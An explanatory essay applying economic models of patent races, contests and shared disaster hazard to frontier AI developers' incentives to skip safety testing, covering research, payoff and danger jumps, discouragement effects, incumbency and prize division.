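# How the shape of capability progress changes incentives in frontier AI races

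## Background: what a development race is and what shapes progress can take

A research race is a contest in which several parties invest to reach an advance, and the first to reach it gains more than the rest. Drug companies race for patents, and scientists race for credit. Frontier developers, the organisations that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, race for customers and investors, and perhaps for political and military influence. If a developer spends a month checking its work, a rival can use that month to catch up. How much the delay matters depends on what each developer stands to win and on the shape of progress, which may come in small, steady steps or in leaps.

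Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B, meaning that B's best model will be able to do in three months what A's can do today. Both have a new model almost ready, and the safety staff at both want another month to test it. If A takes the month and B does not, A's lead falls to two months. If A skips it, A is cutting corners, which means forgoing safety work, testing or delay to move faster.

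The dilemma is much older than AI. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) describes a drug company that has kept a promising molecule secret. Each further test makes the final drug safer and more effective but gives a competitor more time to bring out a substitute. The paper also mentions Charles Darwin, who from 1856 wavered between writing a full account of evolution and rushing out a sketch before Alfred Russel Wallace published. Darwin had published neither when a parcel from Wallace arrived in 1858, and the Linnean Society heard both men's papers on the same day.

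How much A loses by coming second depends on the prize structure, which is how the reward is divided between the winner and everyone else. Bobtcheff and colleagues assume that the loser gets nothing. A developer that releases a model three months after a rival will usually still find customers, so it loses less than this assumption implies.

A developer's lead can be measured in time, such as three months, or in capability, and it can widen in capability while staying constant in time. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares rivals to identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, yet the second car still passes every post three seconds after the first. Kokotajlo had earlier argued that a lead of between four months and three years could give one party the means to dominate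 the world even if progress stayed smooth. He later judged the argument wrong because he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas that the leader keeps to itself. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries open to everybody, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a great deal. Knowledge that one developer produces and its rivals can use is called a spillover.

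The timing of discoveries and disasters is unpredictable, so economists describe both with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. If developer A has a 10 percent chance each month of making the winning discovery and developer B has an 8 percent chance, A is the favorite every month, but B still wins about four races in nine. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) gives the example of a disaster hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year.

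A's choice may also depend on what it expects B to do. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. If each developer would test if the other did and skip otherwise, then both testing and both skipping are equilibria. Two chief executives have described their position in roughly these terms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that, at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

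### Four meanings of "discontinuous"

People who argue about whether AI progress will be discontinuous often mean different things by "discontinuous", and the differences matter for A's decision. In a baseline world with no jumps, A's best model scores 53 on a capability index and B's scores 50. Each developer gains one point a month, every point earns its owner $1 million a year, and the chance of a serious accident is 0.1 percent a month at every capability level. We can then change one feature at a time and hold the rest fixed.

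A research jump is a sudden gain in one developer's capability or in its chance of success. Suppose B opens a new data centre in month six, on a date it announced a year earlier, and goes from 55 points to 67 within the month. A, at 59, is now eight points behind. A point still earns $1 million, the accident rate is unchanged, and everyone could foresee the jump. A jump can also raise a developer's chance of success before it has anything to sell. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues model a race in which a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can start on the patentable design. Making that invention sharply raises the firm's chance of success.

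Suppose there is no data centre, but a government offers $100 million to the first developer to reach 60 points and nothing to the second. Capability still climbs by one point a month, but the prize creates a payoff jump, a large gain in reward from being slightly ahead at some point, whether or not capability itself jumps. A reaches 60 in month seven and B in month ten, so A could spend a month on testing and still win. If B were only one week behind, that month would cost A the whole $100 million. Patents are designed to work like this, and Fudenberg and colleagues note that payoffs in a patent race are typically "discontinuous in the times of discovery". *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, gives the simpler example of boats, which improve gradually until one can reach the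 next island.

AI Impacts doubts that such thresholds usually bring sudden gains in value. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second is worth a hundred times as much as one that fires at just under. Gunmakers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build it, and the buyer will get a much better gun at a much higher price. This argument is sound for value net of cost. It is less reassuring for A, because the heavy spending is itself the race, and a developer that has already spent the money and is one week short of the threshold can still win or lose the full reward. The example also shows a payoff jump causing a research jump, since the speed of guns may leap from 100 to 500 metres a second once gunmakers spend that much more.

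Progress can also come in small steps and still leave it uncertain who will lead next year. Suppose that in the plain world a coin toss each month decides which developer gains two points while the other gains none. Each still gains one point a month on average, no step is large, no threshold brings a bonus, and the danger is unchanged. But after a year B has a 39 percent chance of being ahead, compared with none under steady progress. If A spends the first month testing, so that B gains that month's two points without a toss, B's chance rises to 50 percent. A follower that becomes the favourite in this way has leapfrogged the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leapfrogging from luck at the finish (B winning with its 8 percent a month against A's 10), and in their models the possibility of leapfrogging does much to determine who stays in the race.

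The remaining meaning is a jump in danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose capability cannot jump because each has a maximum rate of progress. The hazard of a disaster that ends both firms' profits can jump, however. It is zero while the more advanced firm is at or below a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and rises steadily. Once that firm passes the threshold, the hazard may immediately be well above zero. If the threshold for A and B is instead fixed at 55 points and the hazard above it is 2 percent a month, A crosses the threshold after two months, having never gained more than a point a month. A year above the threshold then exposes both firms to about a 21 percent chance of disaster.

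The effect of a pause depends on where the danger comes from. Gan separates state hazard, the danger from having a system of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger from moving to a higher capability. A pause stops step hazard at once, but state hazard continues and falls only as safety knowledge grows. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger comes only from developing the technology, so stopping ends it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they assume that it comes from the system's position above the threshold, so a firm that pauses there stays exposed until safety research catches up.

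### The size of a jump, and the speed of a smooth climb

AI Impacts defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress gained at once. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

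Chess programs provide a real example. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, the best program improved fairly regularly from 1984, with one large leap. Between the ends of 2007 and 2008, the top rating rose 303 points, from 2,935 to 3,238. It had been rising by about 57 points a year, so the leap equaled 5.3 years of progress, or 4.3 after subtracting the year itself. AI Impacts first put the leap at a bit over five years and dated it to 2007, while its later study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, gives four years and the date 2008. The two figures probably differ only because the later one subtracts that year. Some of the gain came from faster computers, which the association introduced at the same time, and the average program on the list gained 120 points.

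Much bigger leaps do occur. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends and reports ten events that clearly broke from a trend by at least a century's worth of progress. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so such jumps are probably rarer in general. The size of a jump also depends on a judgement about which curve to extend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant Victorian steamship, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive but no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, so on those two measures they were a research jump without an obvious payoff jump.

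Years of past progress are a good unit for historians of technology and a poor one for A and B. AI Impacts starts counting at ten years. A jump of four months would not register, and it would be enough to put B in front. (Measured trends in AI are a separate matter from these historical ones.)

Continuous progress can still be fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that the face of Mount Everest is continuous but too steep to ski down. He was describing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. People had called this kind of scenario a "slow takeoff".

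Gan builds a smooth climb of this sort into his model. His capability index runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the climb takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half of the index and about 3 for the second. These numbers are a scenario, not an estimate, but they illustrate how acceleration can widen a capability gap without any sudden jump, even when the lead in time stays the same. If two developers follow this path three months apart, Gan's equations put the leader ahead by about 4 percent of the index when the follower starts, and by half the index when the leader finishes.

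### What skipping the test is worth

Leave aside the revenue from an earlier release. A then gains from skipping its month of testing if

Δp × (W − L) > Δq × S

Here Δp is the extra chance of winning that the month gives A, and W and L are the rewards for winning and losing. Δq is the extra chance of catastrophe from skipping the test, and S is what A itself would lose in a catastrophe, excluding harm to the rest of the world. Suppose winning is worth $100 million more than losing, A's own stake is $150 million, and the test would cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. The right-hand side is then $3 million. In the steady world, with the prize at 60 points, the month gives A no extra chance of winning, so A should test. In the coin-toss world, the lead, prize and danger are the same, but the prize goes to whoever is ahead after a year. The month then raises A's chance of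 winning by 11 percentage points, which is worth $11 million, so A should skip the test.

We need evidence to tell whether each kind of jump raises or lowers this private gain from cutting corners, because the answer isn't obvious for any of them. If a research jump has just put A far ahead, A can take a month for testing with little risk of being overtaken, but that risk grows if B might soon make a similar jump. Payoff jumps raise W − L, but that matters only to developers close enough for a month to change who gets there first. If danger rises suddenly at some level of capability, A has a reason to stop below that level. That reason is weaker if B will reach the level three months later anyway, because A's restraint then removes less of the danger.

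Economists' work on patent races addresses the left-hand side of the inequality. It deals with firms that spend on research with an uncertain outcome, watch their rivals, and decide whether to continue or drop out. Fudenberg and colleagues observe that in many early models a firm's past research has no effect on its current chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead, and they do not call such a contest a race. Gan builds explicitly on this literature.

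The main gap in the patent-race model is that it leaves out the harm one racer's failure can do to the others. A firm that loses a patent race has wasted its research budget, and a drug that fails its trials hurts the company that rushed it, but the other racers are no worse off and may well be better off. Fudenberg and Koh say this is how the older models differ from their own, in which research creates a shared risk of disaster. In Gan's model, too, a catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them stood to gain. Developer A can use a patent-race model to work out how much ground it would lose by testing for a month, but the model doesn't include the chance that B's untested system ruins A as well.

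## Models of research races: when a small lead ends the contest

How far a month of testing sets developer A back depends partly on what developer B does in the meantime. B may be working as fast as it can, or it may have given up because it decided it can't win. Economists' models of research races produce both outcomes, and which one a model produces depends largely on how it describes progress.

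### Races in which nobody can pull ahead

Suppose A and B each roll a die once a month, and the first to roll a six wins the prize. If A has rolled twenty times without a six and B only twice, A's next roll is still no more likely to succeed than B's. This process is memoryless, meaning past effort doesn't change the chance of success today. The most influential early models of research races, published between 1979 and 1982, were all memoryless.

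Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, let each firm choose a research rate x, which is also its hazard rate. The firm pays a running cost c(x) until somebody makes the discovery. If the prize is V, the interest rate is r and there are no fixed costs, the firm's expected profit is

(xV − c(x)) / (r + X)

where X is the sum of all the firms' research rates. The top line is the firm's expected profit per year while the race lasts. Dividing by r + X turns this into a total, allowing for interest and for the chance that somebody ends the race.

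For example, suppose the prize is $100 million, the interest rate is 5 percent, and an annual chance of success x costs 200x² million dollars a year, so that a 20 percent chance costs $8 million a year. A firm with no rival does best at a rate of 11.6 percent a year, while two rivals each choose 18.0 percent. Being in the race is worth $53.7 million to the lone firm but $28.1 million to each rival. A firm with a rival therefore gains more from finishing today rather than continuing to race, so it spends more on speed.

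This result depends on when the firm pays. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm commits its whole research budget at the start, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz made the same assumption in 1980. In their models, each firm does less research as the number of rivals grows beyond two, although the total still rises. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, tried to combine the two arrangements. His firms buy laboratories at the start and pay researchers until the race ends, and more rivals can then raise or lower each firm's effort. A frontier developer has both kinds of cost, so we can't tell from these models whether an extra rival would make it spend more.

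These models agree that no firm gives up because it is behind, since no firm can be ahead. A firm with a 20 percent annual chance of winning $100 million, at a cost of $8 million a year, expects to make $12 million in every year that the race continues, even if its rival started ten years earlier. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) allows firms to adjust their effort to everyone's accumulated knowledge, but in equilibrium they ignore it and respond only to the date. Reinganum attributed this result to the memoryless process and warned that it would not carry over to other assumptions.

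In a memoryless race, progress consists of a single research jump, and no earlier work brings a firm closer to it. This might fit a search for a new idea that anyone could have tomorrow, but it is a poor description of building ever larger models.

Vickers points to another assumption that prevents any firm from gaining a lead in these models, that each firm's luck is independent of its rivals'. Suppose instead that A and B are scaling up the same design, and that a breakthrough will come at some unknown amount of computing power. If A has passed a given amount without finding it, B can't find it below that amount either. However hard B works, it has no chance until it catches up with A.

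### Steady progress and a visible leader

Fudenberg and colleagues begin with a race in which a firm's hazard rate rises smoothly with its experience, measured as the time it has spent on research. Each firm either does research at a fixed cost per year or drops out for good, and each can see what the other is doing. The prize is large enough for one firm to expect a profit alone, but two firms that both started from nothing and never quit would expect to lose money. If one firm starts slightly earlier, the later firm drops out immediately, however small the head start. The paper calls this "ε-preemption", where ε stands for an arbitrarily small quantity.

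This result is surprising because the follower might have almost an even chance of winning. Suppose the prize is $100 million, research costs $12 million a year, and a firm's hazard rate starts at zero and rises by four percentage points with each year of research, ignoring interest. On average, a firm on its own takes 6.3 years, spends $75 million and makes a profit of about $25 million. If two firms start together and neither ever quits, the race lasts 4.4 years on average. Each firm then expects to win $50 million and spend $53 million, for a loss of about $3 million.

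If A has a head start of one month and neither firm ever quits, B wins 49.3 percent of the time. Counting from the moment B enters, A would expect to lose $1.9 million and B $3.4 million, so each would like the other to quit. To find out which firm quits, we have to reason backwards from later in the race.

Both firms' prospects improve as they gain experience and get through the costly early period, when they have little chance of success. After about three months of research, A no longer expects to lose money by continuing, even if B never quits, so B cannot drive it out. B won't reach the same point for another month and a half. With A certain to stay, B expects to lose $1.4 million by continuing, so it quits.

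A few days before that point, A will certainly stay in, because lasting those few days will make it the only one left in the race, which is worth about $28 million. B can work this out too, so it quits then. The same argument applies a few days before that, and so on back to the beginning, so B never starts.

The argument relies on A being guaranteed to stay ahead. B could still get lucky and make the discovery first, but B never becomes the favourite, so A would never be the one to leave the race.

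The result also relies on firms being unable to bind themselves. If B could commit to doing research until the end whatever happened, A would expect a loss from staying and would do better to leave, despite its lead. Fudenberg and colleagues rule this out by allowing only threats that a firm would want to carry out when the time came. In practice, a developer can partly commit itself by spending early, because carrying on costs less once it has paid for a data centre.

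The condition I would worry about most in applying the result to AI is the size of the prize.

If the prize rises from $100 million to $110 million, B expects to make $1.5 million even if A never quits, so B stays. A runner-up that can still sell its model has another reason to stay. The rewards in AI may well be large enough to support several developers, in which case a small lead would not drive any of them out.

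### How a laggard gets back in

A follower has more reason to continue if a research jump might put it in the lead. A follower can take the lead this way in the two-stage race modeled by Fudenberg and colleagues, where a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can develop the patentable design.

Suppose the annual chance of success is μ in the first stage and θ in the second, and that research costs c1 a year in the first stage and c2 in the second. With constant chances, a firm that is alone in the second stage has an expected value of

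(θV − c2) / (r + θ)

If both firms reach the second stage, each has an expected value of

(θV − c2) / (r + 2θ)

A firm in the second stage earns the same expected profit per year whether it is alone or has a rival, but the race ends sooner with a rival. Let V = 100, θ = μ = 0.2, c1 = 7.5, c2 = 8 and r = 0.05, with money in millions of dollars. Being alone in the second stage is worth (20 − 8)/0.25 = 48, and sharing it is worth (20 − 8)/0.45 = 26.67.

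First suppose that neither firm ever quits, and that A has finished the first stage while B has not. A earns 12 a year in expectation, and there is a 20 percent annual chance that B catches up, which would leave A with 26.67. B pays 7.5 a year for that same chance of reaching 26.67. Their values are

A: (12 + 0.2 × 26.67) / 0.45 = 38.52

B: (0.2 × 26.67 − 7.5) / 0.45 = −4.81

At the start, each firm has a 20 percent annual chance of becoming the leader and a 20 percent annual chance of becoming the laggard, and it pays 7.5 a year. Its value is

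(0.2 × 38.52 + 0.2 × (−4.81) − 7.5) / 0.45 = −1.69

A race in which nobody ever quits therefore loses money for both. But a laggard doesn't have to stay and lose 4.81. It can quit and lose nothing more, and the leader is then alone in the second stage, with a value of 48. The value at the start becomes

(0.2 × 48 + 0.2 × 0 − 7.5) / 0.45 = 4.67

So both firms enter and compete until one finishes the first stage. Each is willing to race because whichever falls behind will give up, which raises the value of getting ahead from 38.52 to 48 and removes the cost of chasing a leader. The first stage takes 2.5 years on average with both firms working on it, compared with 5 years for one firm. Progress then slows because the remaining firm works alone, and it needs another 5 years on average.

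In this example a head start in the first stage gives no advantage, because the chance of success there is constant. Fudenberg and colleagues also let that chance rise with experience. The follower may then drop out at once, race for a limited time or race to the end, depending on the model's parameters. A firm with enough first-stage experience will carry on even if its rival has already made the preliminary invention. A follower can therefore drive out a more experienced firm only if it makes that invention before the other firm has gained that much experience.

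Followers can also catch up without luck if the leader can't see their progress as it happens. In another of the paper's models, each firm advances zero, one or two steps per period and learns what its rival did only after the period ends. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. The first firm to complete a set number of steps wins, and if both finish in the same period, the prize goes to the one that has gone further.

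Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. A has one step left and B has two. If A expected B to quit, it would take the cheap single step, and B could then draw level by taking two. If A always took two steps, B would quit, and A would be wasting money. Neither firm can afford to be predictable, so both randomise. A takes two steps 60 percent of the time, and B gives chase 24 percent of the time. B's chance of tying is just enough to pay for the chase:

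0.4 × 50 − 20 = 0

When the firms are level and near enough to the finish, both go at full speed. A firm that falls two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader goes on at the cheap pace. If the delay in observing a rival is cut in half, so is the largest gap at which a follower will compete. As the delay shrinks to nothing, so does that gap, and a tiny lead is again enough to end the contest. (Delays have other effects when the racers also share a danger.)

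Progress in this model is steady and predictable, so the competition comes from what the firms can't see rather than from research jumps. Firm A may find it hard to tell hidden progress from a jump, because a rival that has worked quietly for six months seems to leap forward on the day it announces its results.

### How hard the leader and the laggard work

In many of these models, a firm either races or quits. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) describes two firms that take turns choosing how far to advance, with no luck or hidden information. Usually one firm is strong enough to win whatever the other does, so the other spends nothing and the winner behaves as if it had no rival. If the contest is close enough for the first move to matter, the firm that moves first makes one large advance to put itself out of reach, then continues at the pace it would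 choose without a rival.

A firm's strength depends on how close it is to the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it turns money into progress. Vickers works out a case in which progress per period rises less than proportionally with spending and the time between moves is very short. If progress rises with the square root of spending and the firms are equally patient, a firm that values the prize four times as much as its rival can start almost twice as far from the finish and still win. An incumbent may value a prize more than a newcomer does for reasons that concern the reward rather than the race.

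When progress depends partly on luck, the laggard no longer stops completely. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them closes. Vickers had solved a simple version in his thesis, where the prize goes to the first firm to get a certain number of stages ahead, as in a tug-of-war. When one firm is a single stage ahead, it works as hard as it did when they were level, and its rival works half as hard. At a lead of two stages, the leader works at half the level rate and the laggard at an eighth, so the leader is four times as likely to complete the next stage.

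Most research races have a finishing line, so his other model is more useful here. In it, the first firm to complete a given number of stages wins. The table shows his results for a race of three stages, with the prize set to 1. Effort is each firm's hazard rate for completing its current stage, and the firms' efforts determine their chances of winning.

| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Combined effort | Leader's chance of winning |
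|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 (level) | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.598 | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 | 0.498 | 77% |
| 1, 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 0.239 | 94% |
| 2, 2 (level) | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.718 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 0.628 | 80% |
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 50% |

Completing a single stage can raise or lower the firms' combined effort. If the firms are at 1, 2 and the follower completes a stage, combined effort more than doubles, from 0.628 to 1.333. If they are at 2, 3 and the leader completes a stage, combined effort falls by about half, from 0.498 to 0.239. Most of the fall comes from the leader, whose lead is now safe enough for it to slow down.

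Economists call the laggard's loss of motivation the discouragement effect. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) also finds it in a two-stage race with random progress, where the leader invests more than the follower and both speed up if the follower catches up. The effect does not depend on dividing research into stages, since *Racing Under Uncertainty* recasts the 1987 model with continuous time and progress and finds a similar effect in the cases it solves exactly.

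The laggard keeps going in these models partly because a little research costs almost nothing. That assumption is probably wrong for frontier AI, where a competitive training run has a large minimum cost. A discouraged developer might then leave the frontier, as in the models with a fixed cost, or turn to smaller AI models. The effect itself is also in some doubt. *Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory test of the 1987 model, gave it only limited support, and leaders did not invest more than close followers.

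### Progress in secret

In the models so far, the winner is the first to reach a fixed goal. A developer with a working model faces a different choice: whether to release it now or improve it first. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study this choice for two firms whose innovations improve by random amounts at random times. Neither firm can see the other's progress. Each pays a running cost until one ends the race by claiming a prize, which is larger the better its innovation is at that point. The other firm always gets less than it would have got by moving first.

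In this model's equilibrium, each firm stops as soon as its innovation is better than some threshold, and the threshold falls over time. A firm that has heard nothing from its rival knows only that the rival hasn't yet reached the threshold. As time passes, the firm worries more that the rival is about to get there and becomes more willing to settle for a weaker result. In June, it may release an innovation that it would have held back and improved in January.

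Under some technical conditions, the race would end sooner if both firms could see each other's progress. A firm that sees its rival nearing release will want to release first, so the rival will want to release even earlier, and both become willing to stop at much weaker innovations. Secrecy interrupts this reasoning because neither firm knows whether the other is close.

In the earlier models, a visible lead made the follower quit and let the leader relax. Hopenhayn and Squintani's result differs because a follower in their race can claim the prize immediately with an inferior product, without first reaching a fixed finishing line. Frontier developers are in both kinds of race at once, since they can release what they have while still working towards something much more capable. Better information about rivals could therefore calm the contest over the distant goal and speed up the next release.

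### What research jumps do to effort

The possibility of a breakthrough tends to keep followers in the race. When progress is steady and visible, a follower may have no hope of taking the lead and so no reason to spend money. If a lucky breakthrough could put it in front, continuing may be worthwhile, and the leader has to keep up its effort. More firms then stay in for longer, and the early part of the race goes faster.

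The effect of a jump depends on who made it. A jump that extends the leader's advantage discourages the follower and usually reduces total effort. If the follower jumps and draws level, both firms work harder. But if it jumps far past the old leader, the old leader may give up. To predict whether a race will speed up, we would need to know how large the jump is compared with the existing gap, and whether another jump could follow.

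When everybody can foresee a jump, the firm with the weaker model can be the one in the lead. Fudenberg and colleagues judge which firm is behind by the expected time left until discovery rather than by achievements so far. In the earlier example, B had a data centre due to open in month six that would take it from 55 points to 67. If the finishing line is at 70 points, B leads by this measure as soon as it can count on the data centre, even though A has the better model. A's current score would therefore be a poor guide to which firm should be discouraged.

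None of these models includes safety. When a leader slows down after a laggard gives up, it does so to save money, because faster research costs more. A frontier developer in that position could spend the extra time on testing, but the models include no incentive to do so.

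## Models of reward: incumbents, prizes and spillovers

A leader that already sells a good product has another reason to take its time, because its next product will draw customers away from the current one. Gilbert's (2006) survey of economists' work on competition and innovation, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as a firm's profit if it invests in research minus its profit if it doesn't. Two firms that would earn the same from an invention can therefore value it differently if their profits without it differ.

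Suppose developer A sells the only frontier model and earns a profit of $100 million a year, while developer B is a newcomer with nothing to sell. If A makes a small advance, its profit rises to $110 million. If B makes it instead, the two compete for customers, and A earns $40 million and B $50 million. Economists call an advance drastic when it is so good that the old technology no longer limits what the new one's owner can charge. In that case, whichever developer makes the advance earns $200 million and the other earns nothing. "Drastic" refers to the jump in payoff, and developers may reach such an advance through small, steady research steps.

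### Paying to keep a rival out

*Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1982) treats a patent race as an auction in which the firm that spends the most is certain to win. For example, an incumbent, A, and a potential entrant, B, might compete to patent a small advance. B would pay up to $50 million a year for the patent. A would pay up to $70 million, because it would earn $110 million a year with the patent but only $40 million if B got it, so A wins. Only $10 million of the $70 million comes from having a better product. The other $60 million is what A gains by keeping B out, and A might buy the patent and never use it.

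A can outbid B because competition reduces total profit. The two firms would earn $90 million between them, while A alone would earn $110 million. A loses this advantage if the advance is drastic, because B would also become a monopolist if it won. Each firm would then pay up to $200 million.

Vickers shows that preemption soon becomes too expensive if there are several ways into the market. If either of two patents would let B in, A has to outbid B for both, which costs $100 million to protect only $70 million. Preemption is also weaker when there are several incumbents, because each wants the newcomer kept out but would rather another incumbent paid for it. Frontier AI has several incumbents and probably many routes to a competitive model, so one developer seems unlikely to keep newcomers out for long this way.

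In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) objected that B could win the patent and then sell it to A. The two firms could share the $20 million that competition would have destroyed, and whichever was better at research would win the race. Vickers thought competition authorities would rarely allow such a sale.

### Waiting while the old product still sells

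Reinganum reached a different result in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983), where more research raises a firm's chance of success without guaranteeing it. If A fails to make the discovery this year, B may well fail too, and A then keeps earning $100 million. A drastic advance would add only $100 million to A's earnings but would bring B the full $200 million, so A has less to gain. Kenneth Arrow identified this weaker incentive for monopolists in 1962, and economists call it the replacement effect.

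A's incentive depends on how soon it expects B to succeed. A drastic advance is worth $100 million a year to A if B has almost no chance, and $200 million if B is about to succeed. For a small advance, A's gain lies between $10 million and $70 million. B's gain stays at $200 million for a drastic advance and $50 million for a small one.

Vickers writes the two firms' expected values as

A: (π + xV + yV_A − c(x)) / (r + x + y)

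B: (yV_B − c(y)) / (r + x + y)

As before, x and y are hazard rates, c is the yearly cost of research, and r is the interest rate. A's current yearly profit is π. V is the total value to A of winning, V_A is what A keeps if B wins, and V_B is the value to B of winning. The table gives the equilibrium efforts for the profits above, assuming an interest rate of 10 percent and a research cost that rises with the square of the hazard rate. A hazard rate of 0.1 costs $40 million a year when research is expensive and $4 million when it is cheap.

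| Advance | Research | A's effort (incumbent) | B's effort (newcomer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Expensive | 0.034 | 0.052 |
| Small | Cheap | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Drastic | Expensive | 0.161 | 0.185 |
| Drastic | Cheap | 1.66 | 1.69 |

When research is expensive, the newcomer works harder than the incumbent for both small and drastic advances. When research is cheap, somebody will probably succeed soon, so the incumbent can't count on its present profits for long. It then works harder than the newcomer for a small advance and almost as hard for a drastic one. The replacement effect is therefore weak where progress is fast, as it is in AI.

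The two papers differ mainly in what they assume happens if the incumbent doesn't win. In the auction, somebody always wins at once, so A compares winning with losing to B. When discovery is uncertain, A compares winning partly with another year in which nothing changes. Reinganum attributed the difference in results to uncertainty alone. Vickers considers that overstated, because the models also differ in who commits first. Gilbert and Newbery constructed an example with no uncertainty about research in which the newcomer is still more likely to win. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* keeps the uncertainty but lets the incumbent commit to its research budget first, with free entry for outsiders. The incumbent then invests more than any outsider, because if it invested less, outsiders would make up the difference and it would not keep its old profits any longer.

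The replacement effect also makes delay less costly for an incumbent than for a newcomer with the same product. Leaving aside the risk that a rival gets there first, a month spent testing a drastic advance costs A about $8 million in lost profit and B about $17 million. For a small advance, the figures are $0.8 million and $4.2 million. The incumbent can therefore afford to test for longer, until it thinks the newcomer is about to release.

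This advantage may be smaller for AI models than for the factory processes that Arrow studied. A manufacturer usually abandons an old process once it has a better one, but a developer can sell an old model cheaply beside an expensive new one. Gilbert describes models in which a monopolist gains more than a newcomer from a new product because selling both products lets it charge different customers different prices. In the example, A's profit after a small advance might then be well above $110 million, and each month of delay would cost it more.

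### One prize or several

A's reward also depends on how much the runner-up gets. In the earlier coin-toss example, A should skip its month of testing because winning is worth $100 million more than losing. If the two developers divided the same $100 million and the runner-up got more than about $36 million, A should test.

That calculation holds everyone's effort fixed. Contest theory, the economics of prizes awarded by rank, analyzes how dividing the reward changes effort. The effect depends on whether each extra unit of effort costs less than the last (concave costs), the same (linear costs) or more (convex costs). *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) models contestants who know their own ability but not their rivals'. A single prize produces the most effort when costs are concave or linear, but several prizes may produce more when costs are convex.

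A version without hidden abilities shows why. Suppose three developers compete for a total reward of 1, the greatest effort wins, and an effort of x costs x², so doubling effort quadruples the cost. In equilibrium, each developer picks its effort at random. If the winner takes everything, efforts range from 0 to 1 and average 0.50. If the top two share the reward equally, efforts range from 0 to 0.71 and average 0.56. Each developer spends a third of the reward on average in both cases, but the single prize makes very high efforts more attractive, and convex costs make those efforts disproportionately expensive. If an effort of x costs √x instead, the single prize produces more effort on average, 0.20 against 0.13.

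For AI, the highest effort may matter more than the average, because it determines how fast the frontier moves. In the convex example, the highest of the three efforts averages 0.75 under winner-take-all and 0.67 when the top two share the prize. A single prize can therefore raise the leading developer's effort while lowering the typical developer's.

Developers choose how much to gamble as well as how hard to work. In *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023), each contestant can add any amount of luck to its result, provided the average stays the same. Winner-take-all then produces at least as much effort as any other division of the prize, whatever the shape of the cost function. With three contestants and a cost of x² for effort x, each chooses an effort of 0.41 whether the winner takes the whole prize or the top two share it. But their results range from 0 to 1.22 under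 winner-take-all, and only from 0 to 0.61 when the top two share. Contestants gamble more under winner-take-all because a mediocre result earns nothing.

In this model, a payoff jump makes research jumps more likely. A developer facing winner-take-all rewards would put more money into ideas that will probably fail but might put it far ahead. (The gamble is with the developer's own result, and the model contains no accidents.)

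Dividing the reward also affects who takes part. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model a contest to build an AI that can solve any kind of problem as well as a person can. If the winner takes everything, only the most competitive teams enter. An intermediate prize, for progress short of the final goal, leads to more research and makes it more likely that somebody builds the system. Current AI revenue works much like an intermediate prize. It reduces the loss from coming second, which should reduce the pressure to skip a test, but it also pays for more developers to stay at the frontier. Naudé and Dimitri propose taxing AI to reduce the rewards.

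### How speed turns a short lead into a large one

Smooth progress can still create a payoff jump if it is fast enough. Suppose A is six months ahead of B. If both gain one point of capability a month, A leads by six points, but at ten points a month it leads by 60. Where customers or armies care about the gap in capability, the same head start then brings a far larger reward. A also forgoes ten points instead of one for each month it spends testing, unless faster AI also speeds up the testing.

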